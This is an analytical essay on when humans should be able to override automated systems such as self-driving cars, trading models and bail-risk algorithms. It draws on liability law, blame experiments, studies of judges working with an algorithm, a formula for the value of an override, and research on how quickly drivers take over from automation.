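Economists usually don't ask people to justify their tastes. Nobody calls a home cook irrational for making dinner when she knows the restaurant next door makes a better one for the same money. People save so they can live the life they want, and that life may include making their own financial decisions. On this view, a client who knowingly chooses the account with the $50 button has made no mistake, and a firm that removed the button for her own good would be overriding a decision that only she is entitled to make.

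This seems right, but it protects fewer people than it first appears to. It covers only those who know roughly how much worse they do by keeping control, and the experiments suggest that many don't know. Someone who relies on her own forecasts because she wrongly thinks they are better has not chosen to accept worse results in exchange for control, and telling her about her mistake respects her choice more than leaving her alone would.

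It also applies only to losses that fall on the person who chooses. A driver who takes over from a safer machine because he enjoys being in charge puts his passengers and anyone crossing the road at greater risk, and they have not agreed to it. Society already lets people drive for pleasure, so a small added risk may be acceptable, but the driver's preference cannot determine how large that risk may be.

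Wanting to feel in control gives professionals almost no justification for overriding a model that does better. If a fund manager cancels the model's trades because she likes to feel that the portfolio is hers, she is spending her clients' money on her own satisfaction. She may still have good reasons to overrule the model, but they have to be reasons her clients would accept.

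## Responsibility and the legal demand for a human in charge

A fund manager's clients might want her to be able to overrule the model even if she forecasts worse than it does, so that they can hold somebody to account when they lose money. People also want somebody to hold to account after a car crash. The argument is that somebody must answer for the harm an automated decision causes. A machine cannot answer for anything, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control. A human must therefore be in control, and an override gives them that control.

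This argument can hold even if the override never improves a decision. It depends on whether "answer" means explaining what happened, paying for the damage, fixing the cause or accepting punishment. It is most convincing for punishment, because it is plainly unfair to punish a person for something she could not have prevented. It is less convincing for payment, since people often pay for harm they did not control.

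### Can a company answer for a machine?

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the law could make a company pay for what its machine does. One is to treat the machine like an employee. American employers generally take on an employee's full share of liability. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for owing the victim full damages.

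The other way is to treat the machine as a product. Under strict product liability, a maker pays for the harm a defective product does even if nobody proves the maker was careless. The EU will apply this rule to AI products released from December 9, 2026. No American state has enacted such a rule for AI. The usual justification is that a maker can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers. Similarly, Knight Capital bore the loss and paid the penalty when its machine made trades that no person had chosen.

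A company cannot go to prison, however, and a rich one may treat compensation as a running cost. A regulator can respond by suspending the company's permit or by holding the executive who approved the software personally responsible. That executive has much more control than a passenger with a stop button, so if the public needs a human to blame, the executive is a better choice than the passenger.

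People do not automatically blame the company, though. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories in which a generative AI system was involved in accidental harm, such as the loss of a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

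One juror first assigned 10 percent of the responsibility to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The juror later removed the AI's share, lowered the company's to 30 percent, and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. If the juror had held the company responsible for the AI's share, the company's total would have risen to 55 percent.

In 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they did not shift its full share of the blame to the company. That figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. In 27 percent of cases, they gave the company less than its proportional share. Some of this may have been reasonable, because the researchers wrote two of the stories so that the company did not help cause the harm. None of the stories involved a car or an investment. Still, the experiment suggests that lawmakers who want companies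 to answer for their machines need to say so in a rule, because jurors may otherwise blame the user or the victim.

### The moral crumple zone

An override gives a person control only if she can tell what is happening and act in time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person who can't to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

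One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

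The operators' override was harmful, and a local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps on. But the designers had given them the power to override without the information they needed to use it well. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The plane crashed into the Atlantic about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. One pilot had kept raising the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning misled him by stopping when the nose was far too high and restarting whenever he began to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points out that under US certification rules, an autopilot counts as working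 correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is at fault under those rules.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign that something was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. Elish chose these cases to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed. They suggest that an operator is most likely to be blamed when she had some power to act and the news breaks before the investigation, as it did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

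### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, ran five experiments. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver steered toward a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated each driver's responsibility for the death from 0 to 100.

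When only one driver erred, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame on the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 786 | 16.9 |
| Second | 382 | 17.5 |
| Third, with a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Fourth, with realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
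| Fifth, a repeat of the fourth with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fifth experiment is the best guide to American opinion, and its gap is small. Allowing for chance, the gap could be from about 1 to 4 points. The public seems to blame the human and the machine almost equally when both fail.

Participants judged the machine less harshly when it was paired with a human. In the first experiment, they gave it 68 points when both drivers were machines, 57 when it drove and a human was meant to watch, and 53 when the human drove and it was meant to watch. In two experiments reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed a machine driving alone more than a human driver who made the same mistake.

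People also seem to make little allowance for whether a driver could have avoided a crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 people about a car that crashed after it suddenly asked its driver to take over and he failed to do so. In different versions, the driver had been watching the road, using the car's screen or daydreaming. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not shift any blame to the manufacturer. They held the driver mainly responsible even when he had been paying full attention, and rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower. It is fair to blame a driver who was reading the news, but much harder to defend that judgement when he was watching the road and had no time to react.

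Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted the blame to the car or its maker if the occupant could not override the car. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues found that people hold humans less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the humans have less control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), where this finding appears, adds that humans can still bear some of the blame even at high levels of automation.

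Having an override can therefore expose a person to blame without making her safer. If a robotaxi with no controls hits a cyclist, nobody can reasonably blame the passenger, but if she had a stop button, people could ask why she didn't press it. A passenger who doubts she would react in time has a good reason to prefer the taxi without the button.

### Blame for overriding

The drivers in these stories took the blame for failing to override, but professionals who work with an algorithm's advice may have more to fear from an override that goes wrong.

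In Kentucky, judges decide by phone, within minutes, whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail. By early 2011 they could consult an algorithm's rating of the risk (low, moderate or high) that the person would miss court or be rearrested. A law that took effect that June added a recommendation to release people with low or moderate ratings without requiring money. The algorithm still calculated the ratings the same way. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

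Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 of these decisions. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges required no money rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent, relative to the trend in high-risk cases. Judges already had access to the rating behind the recommendation, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it mattered only as information. Part of the rise may have come from judges who had ignored the ratings until the law made them part of the conversation. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

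Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge could say she had followed it if a released person committed a crime. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure fear of blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models mathematically how protection from blame for following an algorithm could suppress useful overrides. In the model, a decision-maker suffers more personally from a mistake if she made it by going against the algorithm. Suppose a fund manager is deciding whether to cancel a model's trade, and wrongly cancelling it would cost her clients as much as wrongly letting it through. She should cancel if she thinks the trade is more likely than not to be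 a mistake. But if her firm forgives losses on the model's trades and punishes losses from overrides, wrongly cancelling might feel three times as bad to her as wrongly letting the trade through. She will then cancel only if she is more than 75 percent sure the trade is a mistake, so one that she thinks is 70 percent likely to be a mistake will go ahead.

The manager's fear lowers both her hit rate and her false override rate. This harms her clients if her judgement is good, but may protect them if she overrates it, as many participants in the forecasting experiments did. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should sometimes make no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the person has no advice to defy. A firm could also judge losses from overrides and losses from inaction by the same standard. Otherwise, the manager has a reason to leave the decisions to the model, even though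 the firm put her in charge so that somebody would answer for the results.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mostly gave developers more time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, and the content of the human oversight rules is unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

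Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to self-driving cars or to ordinary robo-advisers. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it revises those rules. The Act's list of high-risk financial uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. These rights could help someone whom a robo-adviser rejects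 as a client. They have little bearing on driving, since automatic braking isn't based on anyone's personal profile.

Putting a human at the end of the process does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making Article 22's exception for contracts easier to use.

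Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an approved car is a *user-in-charge* while the car is driving itself. She is not criminally liable for how it drives, and the company behind the self-driving system is responsible for the driving instead. She must still take over if the car gives proper warning. On trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car.

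The Act thus lets a person keep the controls without being blamed for the failures of a system she isn't controlling. But once she takes the wheel, she ordinarily becomes responsible for the driving again, which gives her a reason to leave the car alone even when she doubts it. The government says it aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

American federal rules cover a vehicle's equipment, and they have become less strict about requiring controls for a human. In 2022 NHTSA changed its crash-protection standards so that a self-driving vehicle could meet them without a steering wheel. Other standards were still written for vehicles with a driver, including one that required a foot-operated brake. The maker of a car without pedals therefore needed an exemption, which normally covered no more than 2,500 vehicles a year if they were for sale. In August 2025 the agency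 granted an exemption for demonstrations to Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. The next month the agency announced plans to update several of the standards.

Under EU rules, a firm that gives automated investment advice remains fully responsible for checking that an investment suits the client, even if an electronic system does the checking. In the United States, SEC staff told robo-advisers in 2017 that they have the same fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interest as other registered advisers, and suggested that they test and monitor their algorithms. Neither set of rules requires a human to approve each recommendation, although separate rules cover the power to shut down automated trading.

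The rules closest to driving and investing therefore mostly hold a company responsible for the machine's decisions, without requiring that a human be able to override each one. They separate responsibility from the power to override, while people who argue for a human in charge treat the two as linked.

### Does required oversight work?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively. People generally cannot, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Green argues that the requirement then does harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's seller can blame that human. Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm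 at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would then open the justification and evidence to public review.

Green was writing about governments, but the criticism also fits supervised automation in cars. Because the driver is supposed to catch errors, a carmaker can sell a system that sometimes runs stop signs. If the driver misses an error, the company can say that the driver should have been watching.

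The best reply is that a human check does more than catch errors. A client whom an algorithm has turned away can supply facts it did not have and get reasons from someone with the power to change the decision. That is worth something even if the reviewer misses many of the algorithm's other mistakes. This reply works well for appeals, where the client brings the problem to the reviewer and there is time to consider it, but not for a driver who has two seconds to notice that the car is about to run a stop sign.

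When human oversight is meant to catch errors, regulators could require companies to test whether it does. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans. A lender could plant faulty decisions among those its staff review, and a carmaker could stage failures in a simulator. If reviewers catch only 10 of 100 planted errors, the company should not claim that they make the system safe or blame them for the errors they miss.

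## When an override helps: the exception the machine cannot see

A fund manager who overrules a better model owes her clients a good reason, and the most convincing one is that she knows something the model's data leave out. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home, however good the formula's record is.

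### What the broken leg proves

The broken-leg case shows that a person should sometimes overrule a formula that usually predicts better than she does, but it depends on some unusual features. Anyone can check whether the man's leg is in plaster. The observer already knows, without needing a study, that people in plaster rarely go out for the evening. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that its makers' data contained few or none. Adding one would not help for long, since the man might be in jail or snowed in, and nobody can list every obstacle beforehand.

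The case does not prove that such facts are common, or that people can distinguish them from facts that only seem important. Suppose the formula puts the chance of a cinema trip at 90 percent, and the observer knows only that the man looked tired at lunch. The formula's odds are nine to one that he will go, so staying at home becomes the better prediction only if such men look tired more than nine times as often before an evening at home as before an evening at the cinema, and few everyday observations are that informative.

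Meehl distinguished *clinical prediction*, in which a person weighs the information in her head, from *statistical prediction*, in which a formula combines it. His 1954 book reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, nearly all concerned success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from serious mental illness. By 1996 Meehl had counted 136 studies, of which no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician.

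In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied to the broken-leg argument. When clinicians are free to overrule a formula, they find too many exceptions and reverse more of its correct conclusions than its wrong ones. Even with extra information, they often still do worse than the formula. The article left open whether clinicians might outperform the formula if they overruled it more sparingly.

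People find too many exceptions because they can remember plenty of times when they were right and the algorithm was wrong, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* imagines an algorithm that is right 75 percent of the time and a person who is right 65 percent of the time, and points out how hard it is to know which to believe in a single case. If the question is yes-or-no and their mistakes are unrelated, the algorithm is right in 62 percent of their disagreements and the person is right in 38 percent.

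### What an override is worth

Whether the power to override does more good than harm depends on how often the machine is wrong, how well the person can tell when it is wrong, and what is at stake. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *h* the person's hit rate, and *f* the person's false override rate. Let *G* be the average gain from correcting an error and *L* the average loss from overriding a correct decision.

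The machine is wrong in a share *e* of decisions. The person overrides a share *h* of those and gains *G* each time. The machine is right in the remaining share, 1 − *e*. She overrides a share *f* of those and loses *L* each time. The average value of her power to override, per decision, is therefore:

*V = e·h·G − (1 − e)·f·L*

Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions (*e* = 0.001), and a person catches 90 percent of its errors (*h* = 0.9) but needlessly overrides 1 percent of its correct decisions (*f* = 0.01). In 100,000 decisions, the person corrects 90 of the machine's 100 errors but spoils 999 of its 99,900 correct decisions, or about 11 for each error corrected.

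If the gain from correcting an error (*G*) equals the loss from spoiling a correct decision (*L*), she does much more harm than good, even though both of her rates look excellent. If *G* is 20 times *L*, her 90 corrections gain 1,800*L* against a loss of 999*L*, so the override does more good than harm. It breaks even when *G* is about 11 times *L*.

The formula holds only if overriding an error always corrects it, but Knight Capital's engineers intervened in a real fault and spread it to seven more servers. If overrides correct only a share *c* of the errors they are used on and otherwise change nothing, the gain shrinks to *e·h·c·G*. With *c* at one half, the person in the example corrects 45 errors instead of 90. Even when *G* is 20 times *L*, she then gains 900*L* and loses 999*L*, so overriding leaves her worse off. If failed corrections also make matters worse, by an average of *M*,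 the net gain falls by a further *e·h·(1 − c)·M*.

*G* is also the average gain on the errors she catches. If she notices mostly small errors, it will be lower than you would expect from the average loss the machine's errors cause. If somebody has to pay her to watch the machine, her wages come out of *V* too.

### Why a better machine needs a more discerning human

An override pays only if the false override rate stays below a certain limit:

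*f < e·h·G ÷ ((1 − e)·L)*

As the machine improves, *e* falls and the limit falls with it. The table gives the limit for a person who catches 90 percent of errors and always corrects them.

| The machine errs once in | Limit on *f* if *G* = *L* | Limit on *f* if *G* = 20*L* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions | 10% | No limit |
| 100 decisions | 0.9% | 18% |
| 1,000 decisions | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 decisions | 0.009% | 0.18% |

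If *G* is 20 times *L*, a person who needlessly overrides 1 percent of correct decisions does more good than harm when the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions. If engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, the same person does more harm than good. Even if she caught every error, she could override at most 0.2 percent of correct decisions before the harm outweighed the benefit.

In practice *h* and *f* may change as the machine improves. Engineers might remove the subtle errors and leave a few glaring ones, such as driving towards a lowered railway barrier, which almost anyone would catch. Or they might remove the glaring errors first, in which case the person's hit rate would fall just as her false overrides became more harmful in comparison.

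Preventing rare disasters can justify overriding even a very good machine, because *G*, the gain from correcting an error, has no upper limit. If a machine errs once in a million decisions and *G* is 10,000 times *L*, the loss from a needless override, a person who catches 90 percent of errors can needlessly override up to 0.9 percent of the machine's correct decisions before her overrides do more harm than good. But needless overrides can cause disasters too. If one in 10,000 causes a disaster as bad as those she prevents, the average loss doubles and the limit falls to 0.45 percent.

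Manual controls both hurt and helped the Mercury astronauts. According to Behavioral Scientist, Alan Shepard tested the manual thrusters on the first crewed flight and forgot to turn them off after restarting the automatic system, which wasted fuel. Scott Carpenter left both systems on for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and landed 250 miles from the target. On John Glenn's flight, the automatic system began firing the thrusters wildly. Glenn switched to manual to save fuel, tried the automatic system again for re-entry, and corrected the capsule's alignment by hand. On the last flight, the automatic system failed, and Gordon Cooper had to align the capsule on all three axes and fire the retrorockets by hand.

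The manual controls probably saved Cooper's life, though they could also have led to Carpenter's death. Six flights are too few to estimate any of the rates in the formula, but it was reasonable to guess that a new and complicated machine would have a high error rate. That guess gets harder to defend as a machine builds up a record. Anyone can make *V* positive by imagining a large enough disaster, so an argument for an override on these grounds needs some evidence that the disaster could happen and that a human would prevent it.

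### Bail judges and their algorithm

A bail judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to measure overrides even though they could observe only how released defendants behaved.

The researchers studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. It recommended release for about 84 percent of defendants and detention for the rest. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations, or 18 percent overall.

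Some judges overrule an algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of that group with the rate for the 80 percent who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

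The algorithm's 80 percent would include some people whom judges had detained, and nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges by rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, so misconduct among the people they released must have been close to the true rate for everyone below that score. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for a range of risk scores.

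On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rates. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the uncertainty range is roughly 42 to 97 percent.

The judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent. For every 100 defendants, that would have meant 17 more people released and about 1.5 more cases of misconduct, which implies a rate of about 9 percent among the people the judges detained, lower than among those they released. The estimate is rough enough that the two groups could have been equally risky, but even then the judges would have achieved little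 by choosing whom to detain.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. They therefore do not seem to be explained by judges having other priorities, such as caring more about violence than about missed court dates. The law in that city also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A similar comparison would be less fair to judges who pass sentence, because they may weigh other aims.

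### What set the better judges apart

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They cannot all have been lucky, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. The estimates were too noisy to identify every good judge with confidence. To find out what set the good judges apart, the researchers split all the judges into two groups, those who were at least 90 percent likely to have done worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, and the stronger group's was 1.5 points lower.

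The stronger judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's complaint about too many exceptions therefore fits most of these judges, but the best ones chose different cases to override, apparently because they made better use of facts that the algorithm left out.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a judge who has the recorded facts that an algorithm uses, plus facts that nobody recorded, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. Irrelevant things such as tiredness also add noise to her decisions. Overriding the algorithm helps if the extra facts improve her decisions by more than the noise harms them.

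Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model of each group's habits. Each model used only the recorded facts to predict whom the judges would release, so it captured their usual decisions but not whatever else influenced them in a particular case. The two models performed almost equally well. The stronger judges did better than their model, so their departures from habit must have reflected useful information. The weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by sticking to their habits.

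The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict it, such as a warning that a defendant posed a threat to others. They also set cash bail more often, without reliable information about what a defendant could pay. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

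Irrelevant events also swayed the weaker judges. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by a different judge, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts. The stronger judges barely changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' drop at about 12 points by the second shift.

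The stronger judges would be hard to identify from their CVs. Experience, politics and legal training made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so one might stand out by chance.

The judges mostly decided before the hearing, from a written report, so the stronger ones were not relying on defendants' faces. Their useful facts were often already on paper, and designers could add many of them to the algorithm. Exceptions that recur often should be included, and a judge then needs some other fact to beat the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent when the researchers replaced the original with a more sophisticated one that used the same inputs.

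### When people decide with a machine's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks beyond bail, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a driver or fund manager often does, the shortfall was 0.27.

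The average combines very different results, depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The second result applies to people who want to overrule a machine with a better record than their own.

One research team ran the same experiment with different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. For every 100 reviews, people with advice changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent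 with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. That would explain both results, though the experiments did not test it directly.

The comparison with the better of the two is demanding because it assumes that somebody knows beforehand which is better. A firm that doesn't know might still prefer the combination as a hedge. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person also made the final choice in every case. An override that people use only in emergencies might do less damage, since they would have fewer chances to overturn a correct decision.

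These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected and analysed 420 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Hardly any of the studies overlap with the earlier ones, but the pattern is the same. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers tested the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were small, so individual entries may be wrong, but random mistakes would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern.

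Combinations did better in both respects when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The studies differed in many other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. The pattern does fit the results from bail, where the stronger judges added information instead of redoing the algorithm's calculations. As of 2024, only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance, and most of the others asked the person and the machine the same question.

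### Which errors people correct

A human monitor who caught the worst errors would be valuable even with a modest hit rate. Sele and Chugunova tested this in their experiment on forecasting students' maths ranks, in which adjustments made the forecasts slightly less accurate. They classed the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, each off by at least 26 percentiles, as large errors.

Participants changed 60 percent of the recommended forecasts with large errors and 64 percent of those with smaller ones. Their changes moved the forecast by an average of 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. If only large errors count as errors, the 60 percent is the hit rate and the 64 percent is the false override rate, so people would have done slightly better by choosing at random which forecasts to change. Most overrides were also too small to correct a large error. A forecast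 that is off by 26 percentiles is still off by more than 16 after a change of 9.6 in the right direction.

However, the participants had no broken leg to find, because they saw only the nine facts that the model used. They also got no feedback on their earlier forecasts. The model made large errors when students did much better or worse than those facts suggested, and nothing on the screen could have shown participants which students these would be. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to check a model's work using only the model's own information, but much weaker evidence about people who know something more.

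Workers on a child welfare hotline knew more than the algorithm they used, since they had the details of the call. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero et al., 2026) describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which these workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when its score misstated the risk to a child, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. That requirement may have helped by discouraging overrides based on a passing doubt.

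People can also override too little. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that prison staff agreed with the system 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its predictions of reoffending were correct. These figures don't show what share of the false alarms staff corrected, because they leave out how often the system predicted reoffending. If it did so for a tenth of prisoners, staff could have corrected at most about two in five of the false alarms. Some staff may have accepted false alarms out of caution, since releasing someone who reoffends is the more visible mistake.

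### From courtrooms to cars and portfolios

The formula for the value of an override applies to both driving and investing, but the rates from these studies don't. A bail judge has a written report and time to read it, while a driver may have two seconds. Estimating how many drivers would do worse than a particular car therefore requires evidence from roads, not the finding that 90 percent of judges did worse than a simple scoring system.

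The reasoning about information carries over better. Most of the time a driver sees the same road as the car's cameras, so she resembles Sele and Chugunova's participants more than the hotline workers. She has an advantage when she understands something that the software misreads, such as a police officer's hand signals or water across the road. These situations are rare, but they favour an override because they can be obvious to a person and very dangerous to get wrong. A vague feeling that the car is too close to the next lane is a much weaker reason to override.

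Unlike a self-driving car, a trading model is wrong very often. If a model loses money on 45 percent of its trades, and its gains and losses are the same average size, a manager who cancels 10 percent of the winning trades needs to cancel only a little over 12 percent of the losing ones to come out ahead. But if she cannot tell the two apart, she will cancel 10 percent of each and give up 10 percent of the model's profit.

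The manager who cancelled the purchase of airline shares had a weaker case than the observer who knew about the broken leg. The broken leg meant the man would not go out, but the shares could still be a good buy after the fleet was grounded. Other investors had read the same news, and their selling may have made the shares cheap. To justify the override, she needed a reason to think the price had not fallen far enough.

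Funds have one advantage over courts, since later prices show what a cancelled trade would have earned. A fund that recorded every override and its reason could find out which managers improve on the model and let only those overrule it. If 55 percent of a skilled manager's cancelled trades would have lost money, compared with 45 percent of trades cancelled at random, the fund would need about 200 of her cancelled trades to have a good chance of telling skill from luck. A manager who overrides the model only five times a year would take 40 years to reach that number.

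## Whether human takeover makes driving safer

Funds can check a cancelled trade against later prices, but nobody can repeat a drive under the same conditions to see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. People therefore argue about takeovers using the available crash figures, most of which don't measure whether taking over made driving safer.

Crash rates for driverless taxis show whether they are safer than human drivers on the same streets. Crash rates for cars with supervised automation reflect both the machine and the human, so a good rate could be due to either. To judge whether takeovers help, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. Even if driverless taxis are safer than human drivers, supervised cars may be no safer, and a driver in a supervised car could still be right to grab the wheel when the car heads for a barrier.

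### Four steps in a few seconds

A driver who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. A Level 3 car does the first step by alerting the driver. Experimenters usually measure the time from the alert until the driver first brakes or steers. A meta-analysis of 129 studies (Zhang et al., 2019, cited in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, 2024) found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 44 mph, a car travels about 175 feet in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, or looking away from the road.

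Takeover times measured in the laboratory may overstate how well drivers take control. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants did a memory exercise while the car drove, until three beeps and a message told them to take over seven seconds before a collision. The alert came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and participants had been told to respond promptly. A commuter who has sat through forty uneventful minutes is likely to be less ready. Takeover times also don't show whether the driver's first use of the wheel or brake was the right one.

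Supervised automation is harder on the driver because there is often no alert. If the software fails to detect a stop sign, it won't warn the driver, who has to notice that the car isn't braking when it should.

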